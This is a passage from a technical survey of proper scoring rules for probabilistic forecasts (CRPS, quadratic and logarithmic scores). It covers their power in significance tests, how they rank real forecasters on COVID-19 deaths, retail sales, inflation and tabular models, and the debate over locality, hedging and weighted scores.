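The test divides by the standard deviation of the differences, so a single extreme day can hide a real difference, to a degree that depends on the score. The next table compares the true distribution $N(0,1)$ with a forecast of $N(0, 1.5^2)$ over 100 independent days. A negative statistic favors the true distribution. The last two columns replace one ordinary day with an outcome of 10. These are worked calculations that use expected values for the ordinary days.

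| Score | Standard deviation of differences | Test statistic | Standard deviation with the outlier | Test statistic with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.092 | −3.0 | 0.096 | −2.6 |
| Quadratic | 0.125 | −2.2 | 0.125 | −2.1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.39 | −3.3 | 2.76 | 0.5 |

Under the logarithmic score, the outlier multiplies the standard deviation by seven and gives the average the wrong sign. The CRPS also rises by several units that day, but by nearly the same amount for both forecasts, so the increases almost cancel when the scores are subtracted. Both quadratic scores rise only to their upper bounds.

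The cancellation fails when the forecast is the outlier. If one model's forecast is 50 units from everyone else's, the CRPS difference that day is about 50. Bosse and colleagues removed a few such forecasts, fewer than 0.2 percent of any model's, because they influenced the averages too much, but advise against doing this in a regular evaluation. The quadratic score is instead sensitive to days with very sharp forecasts. A correctly centred Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 can score −52 on one day, more than a hundred times the size of an ordinary score for $N(0,1)$.

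Without outliers, a test based on the logarithmic score usually needs the least data to tell two forecasts apart. When the true Gaussian is compared with a slightly biased one, a test based on the CRPS needs about 5 percent more days than one based on the logarithmic score for the same power, and a test based on the quadratic score needs about 54 percent more. When the error is a slight one in the spread instead, the figures are 24 and 85 percent (worked calculations).

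Lerch and colleagues explain this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. When one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, no test is more powerful than one based on the likelihood ratio, and the difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio. In their simulations, where the true distribution was normal and the competing forecast was a Student's t, the one-sided test with the logarithmic score had close to the highest possible power.

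The logarithmic score's advantage can disappear when both forecasts are wrong. Another simulation drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy right tail and compared a normal forecast with an equal mixture of that forecast and the true distribution. The mixture is better under every proper score, and tests detected this more often with the CRPS than with the logarithmic score. Versions of the scores that emphasize the tail did not consistently increase the tests' power in either simulation.

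The result also depends on the score in their study of US growth and inflation forecasts from 1985 to 2011, which compared a simple model with one whose parameters and volatility change over time. The more flexible model had the better average score in every case, with p-values between 0.00 and 0.06, except for growth four quarters ahead under the logarithmic score, where the p-value was 0.37.

*Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) found the same for forecasts of financial risk measures. In one comparison, the power was 0.304 with one scoring function and 0.624 with another. In a second setting, the function that had given the higher power gave the lowest. For forecasts of several quantities at once, *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) proposes measuring a score's reliability by its power in such tests. A non-significant result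 under one score is therefore weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

### Signs of a misleading average

A significance test does not reveal whether the average weights the questions sensibly. These symptoms suggest that it doesn't:

- One series supplies most of the difference. Calculate each series' share of the total gap, then drop the largest contributor and rank the forecasts again.
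- The order changes when someone converts one series to other units, or adds more series of one size. The CRPS then mostly reflects the series with large numbers, and the quadratic score those with small ones.
- The order depends on a single day. Check whether that day had an extreme outcome or an extreme forecast, since only a forecasting error of the second sort is one model's alone.
- The model with the better average loses on most series. This can be legitimate, but it means that a few large differences decide the result.
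- The order depends on the reference forecast or on the constant added before taking logarithms.
- The average covers only days that someone selected by their outcomes, such as storms. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster with a deliberate bias of 2.5 had a mean CRPS of 2.05 over all outcomes, against 0.46 for a perfect forecaster. Over the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the biased forecaster came out ahead, 0.79 against 0.96.

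## Real forecasts ranked by both kinds of score

The worked examples show that the CRPS and the quadratic score can rank two flawed forecasts in opposite orders, but not how often this happens with real forecasters. Few studies have scored the same real forecasts with both. Researchers more often compare the CRPS with the logarithmic score, which gives only indirect evidence about the quadratic score. The most direct comparison uses binned inflation forecasts, with the Brier score in place of the quadratic score and the ranked probability score in place of the CRPS.

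### COVID-19 deaths

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, ranked forecasters from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub under the logarithmic score and the CRPS. They used forecasts of weekly deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. The hub stored only quantiles, so they drew a piecewise linear density between the outermost quantiles and added exponential tails. They discarded forecasts with tied or crossing quantiles.

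For each state, date and horizon, they ranked the forecasters who had answered and divided each rank by the number of answers. They then averaged these values for each forecaster. Because they ranked within each question, states with many deaths can't dominate the averages, so differences in scale don't explain any change of order between the two kinds of score. The table shows the ten forecasters who had done best in an earlier evaluation of the hub.

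| Forecaster | Place, logarithmic score | Place, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The hub's ensemble ranks first under both scores, but the two scores rank 12 of the 45 pairs of forecasts in opposite order. Buchweitz and colleagues don't report average scores or significance tests for these ten forecasts, so a jump of four places could come from a small difference in score.

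The width of the forecasts explains most of the changes in rank between the two scores. The four forecasters with the highest variance each ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, and two places higher on average. The four with the lowest variance each ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under the logarithmic score, and 1.75 places higher on average. Width does not explain every change, because these averages fit the table only if one forecaster who fell two places under the CRPS and one who rose three had variances in between.

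The table comes from average ranks, so the asymmetry described in the section on Gaussian forecasts, which concerns average scores, may not explain it. There, of two spreads wrong by the same ratio, the logarithmic score favors the one that is too large and the CRPS the one that is too small. If two Gaussian forecasts have the same mean and nearly the same spread $s$, the narrower one scores better when the outcome lands within $s$ of the mean under the logarithmic score, but only within $0.83s$ under the CRPS. If the spreads are about right, the narrower forecast therefore scores better on 68 percent of the questions under the logarithmic score and 60 percent under the CRPS (worked calculation). Averaging ranks should then help sharp forecasters more under the logarithmic score, the opposite of what happened at the hub.

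Differences between the forecasters' means may be the rest of the explanation. Suppose a sharp forecaster issues $N(7, 1^2)$, a wide one issues $N(5, 3^2)$, and the outcome is 10. The sharp forecast has the closer mean and the better CRPS, 2.44 against 3.43. The wide forecast gives the outcome more density, and it has the better logarithmic score, 3.41 against 5.42, and the better quadratic score, 0.028 against 0.273 (worked calculations). If the hub's forecasters often missed by several of their own standard deviations, such cases would raise the ranks of the wide forecasters under both density-based scores. Buchweitz and colleagues did not test what caused the changes in this table or compute the quadratic score for the hub.

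### Retail sales

The same pattern appeared in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, which asked teams to forecast nine quantiles of future retail sales for many products, levels of aggregation and horizons. Almost 900 teams competed, and the organizers published the forecasts of the best 50. Buchweitz and colleagues converted the quantiles to distributions and averaged ranks as before. When they ranked the teams by the CRPS instead of the logarithmic score, the teams with the widest forecasts dropped and those with the sharpest forecasts rose.

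Two features of the data complicate this result. The organizers had picked the 50 teams by a weighted and scaled quantile loss, which is closely related to the CRPS, so any team that would have done well only under the logarithmic score was probably missing. The forecasts also have only nine quantiles, compared with the hub's 23, so more of the density has to be assumed, which affects the logarithmic score most. This comparison also leaves out the quadratic score.

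### Testing the spread explanation

Buchweitz and colleagues did test the asymmetry itself on real forecasts, in two experiments that changed the spread deliberately.

In the first, they took the hub's forecasts and used smoothed estimates of the mean and variance at each location to standardize the death counts to a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. They then shifted and rescaled every forecast to a chosen mean and spread, keeping its shape, and averaged the scores over all dates, locations and forecasters. They repeated this over a fine grid of means and spreads to map the average score.

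The map for the CRPS looked like the Gaussian one, with too little spread penalized less than too much. The logarithmic score again penalized too little spread more. It also favored forecasts that were too low over those too high by the same amount, which Buchweitz and colleagues attribute to the long right tails of the death forecasts. The true mean and variance did not give the best logarithmic score, because the shapes of the forecasts were wrong. This experiment averages scores instead of ranks, so the theorem applies to it more directly than to the table of forecasters.

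The second experiment used 30 climate models from CMIP6, an international project that collects climate simulations. For each model, Buchweitz and colleagues compared simulated and observed monthly maximum temperatures at 3,055 locations for northern summers from 1950 to 2014. They smoothed the 195 simulated values at each location (three months a year for 65 years) into a density. They shifted each density to the observed mean, so that only the spread and shape could be wrong, and then made a second version with the error in the spread inverted. If a model had 1.5 times the observed spread, the second version had two thirds of the observed spread.

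For all 30 models, making too-wide forecasts too narrow by the same ratio improved the average CRPS divergence, and making too-narrow forecasts too wide improved the average logarithmic divergence. The simulated and observed distributions differed in shape, so the theorem did not guarantee either result. The asymmetry evidently holds even when the shapes differ moderately. But each comparison is between a model and an altered copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show that any two climate models would change places in the ranking.

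The same paper includes the quadratic score only in a simulation, where the truth and the forecasts both followed a Laplace distribution that was symmetric, left-skewed or right-skewed. When the location was correct, the quadratic score favored forecasts with too much spread and the CRPS favored those with too little, as follows from the scaling argument. This supports the expectation that the quadratic score would have moved the hub's wide forecasters in the same direction as the logarithmic score, but nobody has checked this on their forecasts.

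### Inflation forecasts in bins

Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, scored two-year-ahead forecasts of UK inflation from two sources. The first was the Bank of England's Survey of External Forecasters, a quarterly survey of banks, academic institutions and consultancies, mostly in London. Each respondent gives probabilities for a set of inflation ranges, most often six, and the Bank publishes the average probabilities. The second was the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes a fan chart based on a Gaussian with different spreads above and below its peak. The two-year series starts in 1998, so the sample is small.

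Boero and colleagues used the Brier score over the bins, the ranked probability score and the logarithmic score. They illustrate the difference between the scores with a four-bin histogram that gives 0.3 to the bin where the outcome falls and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 to the others. The Brier score is 0.76 and the logarithmic score is 1.20, whichever of the other bins gets the 0.5. If the outcome is in the second bin, the ranked probability score is 0.30 when the 0.5 is in the first bin, next to the outcome, and 0.62 when it is in the fourth (worked calculations).

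According to Machete's summary, the three scores ranked the survey average and the committee's forecasts similarly. For individual respondents, the ranked probability score separated good forecasters from bad ones better than the Brier score. Boero and colleagues attributed this to the ranked probability score's sensitivity to distance. With six bins, a respondent who puts all the probability in one wrong bin gets a Brier score of 2 regardless of how far that bin is from the correct one, while the ranked probability score increases with the distance, from 1 to 5.

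A score with a wider range of values isn't necessarily more discriminating, because its noise can be larger too. The power calculations in the previous section account for noise and agree with the finding, since the CRPS needed about a third fewer outcomes than the quadratic score. That reduction was about as large for spread errors as for bias, so a reward for near misses may not be the whole explanation.

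Boero and colleagues did not use the logarithmic score to rank individual respondents, because inflation sometimes fell in a bin to which a respondent had given zero probability, which leaves the score undefined. They rejected the common fix of substituting an arbitrary large penalty, since the ranking would then depend on the penalty chosen. The survey average largely avoids the problem, because it gives a bin zero probability only if every respondent does.

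### When forecasters skip questions

Real forecasters also start and stop submitting forecasts, so the averages used to rank them cover different outcomes. The simulations in earlier sections avoid this problem. Buchweitz and colleagues cite an analysis of the COVID-19 hub in which only 28 of 71 forecasters had submitted full forecasts for at least 60 percent of the weeks.

Suppose two forecasters always issue the true distribution, which is $N(0,1)$ in quiet quarters and $N(0,2^2)$ in turbulent ones, and the two kinds of quarter are equally common. One forecaster answers every time and the other only in quiet quarters. Their forecasts are equally good, but the one who skips the turbulent quarters has the better average under all three scores (worked calculations):

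| Score | Answers every quarter | Answers only in quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.846 | 0.564 |
| Quadratic | −0.212 | −0.282 |
| Logarithmic | 1.766 | 1.419 |

Boero and colleagues adjust the ranked probability score for this. The adjustment uses an identity that the psychologist Frank Yates derived for the Brier score. For each bin, the mean squared gap between forecast probability and outcome is the sum of four terms:

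- the variance of the forecast probabilities,
- the variance of the outcome indicator, which is 1 when the outcome falls in the bin and 0 otherwise,
- the squared difference between the average forecast probability and the observed frequency,
- minus twice the covariance between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes.

The same identity holds for cumulative probabilities, and hence for the ranked probability score. The outcome variance is the only term entirely outside the forecaster's influence. Boero and colleagues therefore replace the outcome variance over the quarters that a respondent answered with the variance over all quarters. This adjustment doesn't change the score of a respondent who never missed a quarter, but it removes the advantage of a zero outcome variance from someone who answered only while inflation stayed in one bin.

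They found that the adjusted score ranked the respondents more reliably. But the adjustment corrects only one of the four terms, so respondents can still benefit from skipping quarters that are hard to forecast for other reasons. Ranking within each question, as in the COVID-19 table, deals with the same problem by comparing only the forecasters who answered it.

### Squared against logarithmic penalties

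For forecasts that give probabilities to separate categories, Landsgesell and colleagues report that Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers (2013) found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the rankings of the same forecasters by the Brier score, which is quadratic, and by the logarithmic score. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. In the COVID-19 table, the rank correlation between the logarithmic score and the CRPS is 0.62 (worked calculation).

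Machete describes a 2007 comparison by Eric Bickel in which the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores also ranked forecasts differently, but which did not explain why. Machete's theorems may explain it, since the three scores differ in how they treat forecasts that are too certain and forecasts that are not certain enough. This explanation has not been tested on Bickel's data. Neither study uses a distribution-based score, so they show that the choice of penalty alone can change how forecasters rank, even when every score uses the same probabilities.

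### Models for tables of data

The largest comparison is ScoringBench, by Landsgesell and colleagues, which covers 51 models and 101 datasets. In each dataset, the models predict a number from the other columns of a table, such as a house's price from its size and location. Many of them are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. On each of five splits of the data, a model gets at most 2,400 rows to learn from and 600 to predict.

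Landsgesell and colleagues rank the models within each dataset and average the ranks. They also average standardized scores, which preserves the size of the differences. The two methods give nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 for the CRPS and 0.97 for the quadratic score.

EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 had the best mean ranks on the CRPS, 8.72 and 8.73. Landsgesell and colleagues conclude that model rankings depend on the score, and that scores of the same family tend to give similar rankings. The leaderboards in their paper cover the CRPS, the 90 percent interval score and the root mean squared error (RMSE) of point predictions. The project's website has a leaderboard for every score, including the quadratic score.

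These leaderboards also report an effect size for each model's difference from the leader and label it negligible, small, medium or large. Nearly all the differences among the better models count as negligible, but the label means little here. The effect size divides the gap between two models' median scores by the variation of the scores across datasets, which is enormous because the datasets use different units. One version of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, has a median CRPS 26 percent higher than the leader's and a mean rank of 39.0, yet the difference still counts as negligible. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the effect sizes use unstandardized scores.

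Mean ranks are a better guide to which differences are clear. Under the Nemenyi test, which the benchmark uses to compare pairs of models, two models differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least about 8.4 apart (worked calculation). The threshold is high because the test allows for 1,275 possible pairs. No two models swap order between any two of the three printed leaderboards with a significant gap on both, so the changes of order are mostly among models that are close on at least one measure.

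### Training on one score and grading on another

ScoringBench includes many versions of one model, TabPFN 2.5, each fine-tuned (trained further) with a different score as the objective. One might expect each version to do best on the score it was trained on. The table gives mean ranks among all 51 models, where lower is better.

| Fine-tuning objective | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
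| Continuous ranked logarithmic score | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| CRPS | 12.7 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| Squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Quadratic score | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| No fine-tuning | 18.2 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| Cross-entropy (logarithmic score of the bins) | 18.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 90% interval score | 19.7 | 15.5 | 20.2 |

The version trained on a score is not always the best at that score. The version trained on the continuous ranked logarithmic score beats the one trained on the CRPS at the CRPS, and also beats the other two specialists on the measures they were trained on. In their companion paper on fine-tuning, Landsgesell and colleagues say that training and evaluation scores are "not necessarily self-aligned", and suggest choosing the training score by experiment, like any other setting of the model.

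The results fit a weaker version of the guess better, that training on a score tends to improve the rank on that score. The version trained on the interval score is last of the seven on the CRPS but third on the interval score. The version trained on squared error moves up to second on the RMSE. The energy scores, of which the CRPS is the case $\beta = 1$, show a similar pattern. Fine-tuning with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.1 gave mean CRPS ranks of 12.4 to 12.9, which worsened to 15.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 16.8 at $\beta = 1.9$.

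Training on the quadratic score or cross-entropy, which are computed from the density, barely changed the model's results on any of the three measures. Training on the CRPS or its logarithmic counterpart improved all three. None of the measures uses the density, so this apparent advantage for distribution-based training leaves out any improvement the density-based objectives made to the density. The difference on the CRPS between the versions trained on the CRPS and on the quadratic score, 4.9 places, is also not significant.

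Izbicki and Rodrigues instead treat tabular foundation models as density estimators and grade them with the quadratic score, so their results also depend on how they convert each model's output into a density.

One change in ScoringBench is too large to put down to chance. Landsgesell and colleagues took TabICLv2, a foundation model that predicts quantiles, and passed its forecasts through a conformal method, which adjusts a model's distributions using its errors on held-out data. Conformal methods aim at intervals with the stated coverage, yet the adjusted model ranked worse on every printed measure:

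| Measure | TabICLv2 | With the conformal method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 14.1 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| 90% interval score | 12.6 | 33.7 | 21.2 |
| RMSE | 15.9 | 23.2 | 7.3 |

The loss is significant under both scores that evaluate the distribution, but not under the RMSE, which measures only the error of a point prediction. Landsgesell and colleagues explain that TabICLv2 already trains on an approximation of the CRPS, which rewards calibration and sharpness together, so a further adjustment undoes part of what the model learned. They did not isolate that cause, for example by wrapping a similar model trained on a density-based score.

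## Choosing a score before the comparison

Different strictly proper scores can rank the same two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, so an analyst who picks the score after seeing the results can often find one that favors either forecast. Naming the score in advance prevents this. Forecasters also need to know the score because they tune their methods to the one they expect. Five questions about how people will use the forecasts narrow the choice.

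| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Should a near miss count as better than a far one? | CRPS | Quadratic or logarithmic score |
| Does every forecast have a density? | Any of the three | CRPS |
| May a few extreme outcomes decide the result? | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score, or the CRPS if moderate influence is acceptable |
| Is too narrow a worse error than too wide by the same ratio? | Quadratic score, and usually the logarithmic score | CRPS |
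| Does one region of outcomes matter most? | A weighted version of the score | The ordinary version |

The answers can point to different scores, and forecasters disagree most about the near miss.

### Should a near miss count?

People who favor local scores see no reason to care how a forecaster divided probability among things that didn't happen.

Bernardo's 1979 theorem shows that a proper score must be logarithmic if it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. Suppose the score is $s(p(y))$ and the true density is $q$. If the forecaster reports $q$, moving a little probability from one point to another must not change the expected score to first order, or the forecaster could do better by reporting a different density. Raising the density at $x$ changes the expected score at a rate of $q(x)\,s'(q(x))$, so this product must be the same at every $x$. Therefore $s'(p)$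 is proportional to $1/p$, and $s$ is a logarithm.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, opposes using the ranked probability score for football. Analysts often recommend it because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. Suppose two forecasts both give a home win 50 percent, but the first gives a draw 30 percent and an away win 20, while the second reverses those two. If the home team wins, the first forecast gets the better ranked probability score, 0.29 against 0.34 (worked calculation; lower is better), while the two tie on the Brier and logarithmic scores. Wheatcroft argues that this extra credit for the first forecast does not serve the usual aims of scoring, and in his simulations the logarithmic score outperformed the other two.

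His argument is convincing when the aim is to find out which forecast is the true distribution, because the likelihood ratio then contains all the evidence. It is less convincing when every forecast is wrong and larger errors do the user more harm.

Du criticizes non-local scores more directly. He calls a score "implausible" if, for any ratio $r$ above 1, there are two forecasts and an outcome for which the first forecast assigns the outcome $r$ times as much density as the second but gets the worse score. He uses one example for each score to show that the CRPS and the quadratic score are both implausible.

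The first example compares two twin-peaked forecasts of the same shape. In a simple version, forecast A spreads half its probability evenly within 0.25 of −1 and half within 0.25 of 1. Forecast B is forecast A shifted up by 1, so its peaks are at 0 and 2. The second example compares $N(-3, 0.5^2)$ with $N(3, 1)$ when the outcome is below −4. The table gives the scores (worked calculations).

| Forecast | Outcome | Density at outcome | CRPS | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
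|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, peaks at −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | infinite |
| B, peaks at 0 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | −1 | 0 |
| $N(-3, 0.5^2)$ | −4.5 | 0.009 | 1.22 | 0.546 | 4.7 |
| $N(3, 1)$ | −4.5 | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ | 6.94 | 0.282 | 29.0 |

In the first pair, the CRPS favours A, which gave the outcome no probability. This happens because, for a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, however little density the forecast has there. Du adds that the problem can persist over a long record. If all the outcomes fall near 0 and a modeller can only slide the twin-peaked shape along the axis, minimising the CRPS places the gap between the peaks over 0.

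Whether this is a defect depends on the user. All of A's probability is within 1.25 of the outcome, while half of B's is about 2 away, so a user whose losses grow with distance has a reason to prefer A. A user who needs to know which of two distinct things will happen, such as whether a front will arrive before or after the morning, has a reason to prefer B. Staël von Holstein's definition of sensitivity to distance does not rank either forecast above the other. Du notes that Staël von Holstein considered the definition rather restrictive, and that the ranked probability score does not satisfy an alternative definition that Murphy proposed in 1970.

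No such defence works for the second pair. The quadratic score favors $N(3,1)$, which is further from the outcome and gave it far less density, only because a wider forecast has a smaller $\int p^2$. If $N(-3, 0.5^2)$ is the true distribution, this reversal happens on about 6 percent of outcomes, and the true forecast still has a much better average score. But if the outcomes come from $N(-5, 0.5^2)$, the reversal holds on average too. The expected quadratic score is 0.28 for $N(3,1)$, centred eight units away, and 0.54 for $N(-3, 0.5^2)$, centred two units away (worked calculations). Du's case against the quadratic score is therefore stronger than his case against the CRPS, at least when forecasts may be badly misplaced.

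### Scores that come from decisions

The main theoretical argument against insisting on locality comes from *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007), which links proper scores to decision problems. A user picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, and the score is the actual loss from that action. Any such score is proper, because acting on the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss.

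Many of these scores are not local. Suppose a shop loses 1 for every unsold item and 3 for every sale it misses. Its best order is the 75 percent quantile of the demand forecast, and its loss is proportional to the pinball loss at that quantile, which does not depend on the density that the forecast gave to the actual demand.

Du replies that anyone who can write down such a loss should use it directly instead of a general score. He also cites José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, who prefer local scores for "pure inference" problems but accept others for practical ones. His reply narrows the dispute to comparisons made for many users whose decisions differ or are unknown.

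The CRPS has a clear meaning for one such group. Suppose each user worries about one event, "the outcome exceeds $x$". Protection costs $c$, and the event costs an unprotected user 1. The user buys protection whenever the forecast probability $p$ is above $c$. Compare this with a user who knows the future and pays $c$ only when the event is coming:

- If the event happens, the first user overspends by $1-c$ whenever $c$ is above $p$. Averaged over all $c$ from 0 to 1, this is $(1-p)^2/2$.
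- If it does not happen, the first user wastes $c$ whenever $c$ is below $p$. The average is $p^2/2$.

Both results are half the Brier score. The CRPS is the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds $x$, so it is twice the total avoidable expense of users whose thresholds and protection costs are spread evenly. This calculation doesn't use the true distribution, so it answers part of Du's complaint that non-local scores can be interpreted only by reference to an unknown truth.

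The even spread is a strong assumption, though. A farmer who cares only about frost needs the Brier score at 0 °C. Flood protection is often cheap compared with the damage, so people deciding on it have small values of $c$, and their decisions depend on small probabilities that the CRPS weights lightly.

The quadratic score has a comparable reading as the result of a betting game. Divide the axis into narrow intervals of width $h$, and suppose that a ticket on an interval pays 1 if the outcome lands there. A bettor can buy tickets on each interval at prices $hu$, with $u$ spread evenly from zero upwards, and buys whenever the forecast density is above $u$. The total profit approaches

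$$p(y) - \frac12\int p(x)^2\,dx,$$

which is minus half the quadratic score. For $N(20, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 23 °C, the bettor loses 0.006 (worked calculation). The game rewards only the exact interval, and few users of a temperature forecast gain anything from naming the right tenth of a degree. It suits someone who wants to know whether a model has found the correct peaks in a distribution.

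The logarithmic score can also be interpreted through betting. Suppose two gamblers start with equal money and repeatedly spread all of it over the outcomes in proportion to their forecasts, at the same odds. Each round multiplies the ratio of their fortunes by the ratio of the densities they gave the outcome. An average advantage of 0.05 in the logarithmic score makes one gambler about 150 times as rich as the other after 100 rounds (worked calculation). Du prefers this interpretation because the density ratio also makes sense without betting. A difference of 0.69 means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density.

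### Missing densities, extreme outcomes and zero probabilities

If some forecasts are ensembles or contain point masses, density-based scores depend on how the analyst smooths those forecasts, so the CRPS is the safer main score. The analyst can still check the densities roughly by choosing a set of bins in advance and computing the Brier score over them.

When densities exist, the choice of score depends on how much a single surprising outcome should count. Gneiting and Raftery object that the logarithmic score is not robust because it is highly sensitive to extreme cases, and that density-based scores in general give no credit for probability placed near the outcome. Du reports that the economist Reinhard Selten went further in 1998, arguing that using the logarithmic score means taking small differences between small probabilities very seriously and treating a probability of zero for something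 that then happens as "an unforgivable sin".

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster announces 1 in 10,000. Under the logarithmic penalty, the divergence is the same as for announcing 47 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. Under the squared penalty, it is the same as for announcing 49.9 percent. An insurer would probably prefer the logarithmic score here, because the premium should have been ten times higher, but the error would not matter to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

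Riccardo Benedetti defended the infinite penalty in 2010. Buchweitz and colleagues summarise the argument as being that the penalty gives forecasters an incentive to think carefully about every possible event. Opponents answer that it makes forecasters invent tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite score.

A forecaster who knows the rule can mix 1 percent of the historical distribution into any forecast, which worsens the logarithmic score by at most 0.01 on any outcome. If the forecast is $N(20, 1)$, the historical distribution is $N(15, 5^2)$ and the temperature turns out to be 10 °C, mixing improves the score from 50.9 to 7.6 (worked calculations). Selten's objection is stronger when an analyst grades old forecasts whose forecasters did not know which score would apply. The analyst then has to choose the floor, and the ranking may depend on it.

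### Too wide, too narrow, and hedging

If one forecast's spread is too narrow and another's is too wide by the same ratio, the CRPS favors the narrow one. This is a reason to also report a density-based score where overconfidence is dangerous.

Buchweitz and colleagues investigated whether weighting the thresholds could make the CRPS neutral. For a positive quantity, a weight of $1/x$ makes it neutral to errors of scale, and is equivalent to scoring the logarithm of the outcome. But a forecast that is too high then scores better than one that is too low by the same amount. They prove that no weight function, except one that is zero everywhere, removes both asymmetries.

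These asymmetries also give forecasters a reason to report something other than their best estimate. Under a proper score, honest reporting is optimal in expectation for a forecaster who knows the outcome's distribution or has a complete belief about it. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the past distribution perfectly but suspects that its scale will change, without knowing whether it will grow or shrink.

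For example, suppose a waiting time has always followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In future the mean will be either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the forecaster must issue a single exponential distribution. The best choice depends on the score (worked calculations).

| Score | Best mean to announce | Average divergence if the forecaster announces 1 | Average divergence at the best mean |
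|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| Quadratic | 0.88 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| Logarithmic | 1.25 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

A forecaster graded by the CRPS should forecast a longer and more spread-out wait than past data suggest, and one graded by the quadratic score should forecast a shorter one. The CRPS penalizes errors more when the true scale is large, so the forecaster should guard against the larger mean, whereas the quadratic score penalizes errors more when the true scale is small. The direction of the adjustment can differ for other families of distributions.

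This is consistent with propriety. A forecaster who can issue any distribution should announce the equal mixture of the two exponentials, which lowers the average divergence to 0.1125 under both the CRPS and the quadratic score (worked calculation). Hedging improves the expected score only because the forecaster has to stay within one family or doesn't know how far the scale may move. Many real models have these limits. An evaluator who announces a score in advance should therefore expect some forecasters to adjust their spreads to it, and should check coverage separately.

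### When one region of outcomes matters most

Scoring forecasts only on days with a storm, flood or recession, because those days matter more than ordinary ones, makes a forecaster who always predicts disaster look skilful. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They cite the trial of Italian scientists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake as an example of public judgement concentrating on extreme events.

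The dilemma appears under the logarithmic score as well as the CRPS. In the simulation from the warning signs for averages, each outcome comes from $N(\mu, 2/3)$, where $\mu$ changes from case to case, and an "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5. The perfect forecaster has a much better average logarithmic score over all outcomes, but over those above 1.64, the top 5 percent, the extremist does better, with an average of 1.88 against 2.30 (lower is better).

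Scoring only the cases with selected outcomes ranks forecasts the same way as multiplying each score by a weight $w(y)$ that is 1 for those outcomes and 0 for the rest. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that this makes a proper score improper, because the forecast with the best expected score becomes a density proportional to $w(y)\,q(y)$ instead of the true density $q$. If the truth is $N(0,1)$ and only outcomes above 1.64 count, the best strategy is to always forecast an outcome above 1.64, with a mean of about 2.06 (worked calculation).

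Selecting cases by the forecasts is harmless because the forecasts were available before the outcomes. For example, an analyst can look at all the days on which a forecast gave a storm at least a 10 percent chance.

To weight a region properly, the weight has to go inside the integral. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

$$\int w(x)\,\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The threshold-weighted CRPS is a weighted sum of Brier scores, each of which is proper, so the total is proper too. Suppose only thresholds above 30 °C matter and the forecast is $N(28, 2^2)$. The score is 0.01 °C if the temperature reaches 27 °C and 2.69 °C if it reaches 33 °C. Cool days still count, so the score penalizes false alarms. In the simulation with the extremist, putting all the weight on thresholds above 1.64 gives the perfect forecaster a score of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

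The quadratic score has an equally simple weighted version,

$$\int w(x)\,p(x)^2\,dx - 2\,w(y)\,p(y),$$

whose divergence is $\int w\,(p-q)^2\,dx$, by the same algebra as for the unweighted score.

Restricting the logarithmic score to a region takes more care. The censored likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011, is $-\ln p(y)$ when the outcome falls in the region and minus the logarithm of the forecast's total probability outside the region when it does not. Their conditional likelihood score rescales the forecast to the region and ignores outcomes outside it. Two forecasts with the same shape in the region therefore get the same score, even if one gives the region a 1 percent chance and the other 10 percent.

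If the weight is zero outside the region, two forecasts that agree inside it and differ elsewhere get the same threshold-weighted CRPS, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises smoothly instead. Weighting also discards information. In the simulation, a forecaster who ignores $\mu$ and always issues $N(0,1)$ gets a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.019, almost the same as the perfect forecaster's 0.018, although their ordinary CRPS values are clearly different, at 0.57 and 0.46. Lerch and colleagues also found in their power studies that a weighted score doesn't reliably make a significance test more sensitive.

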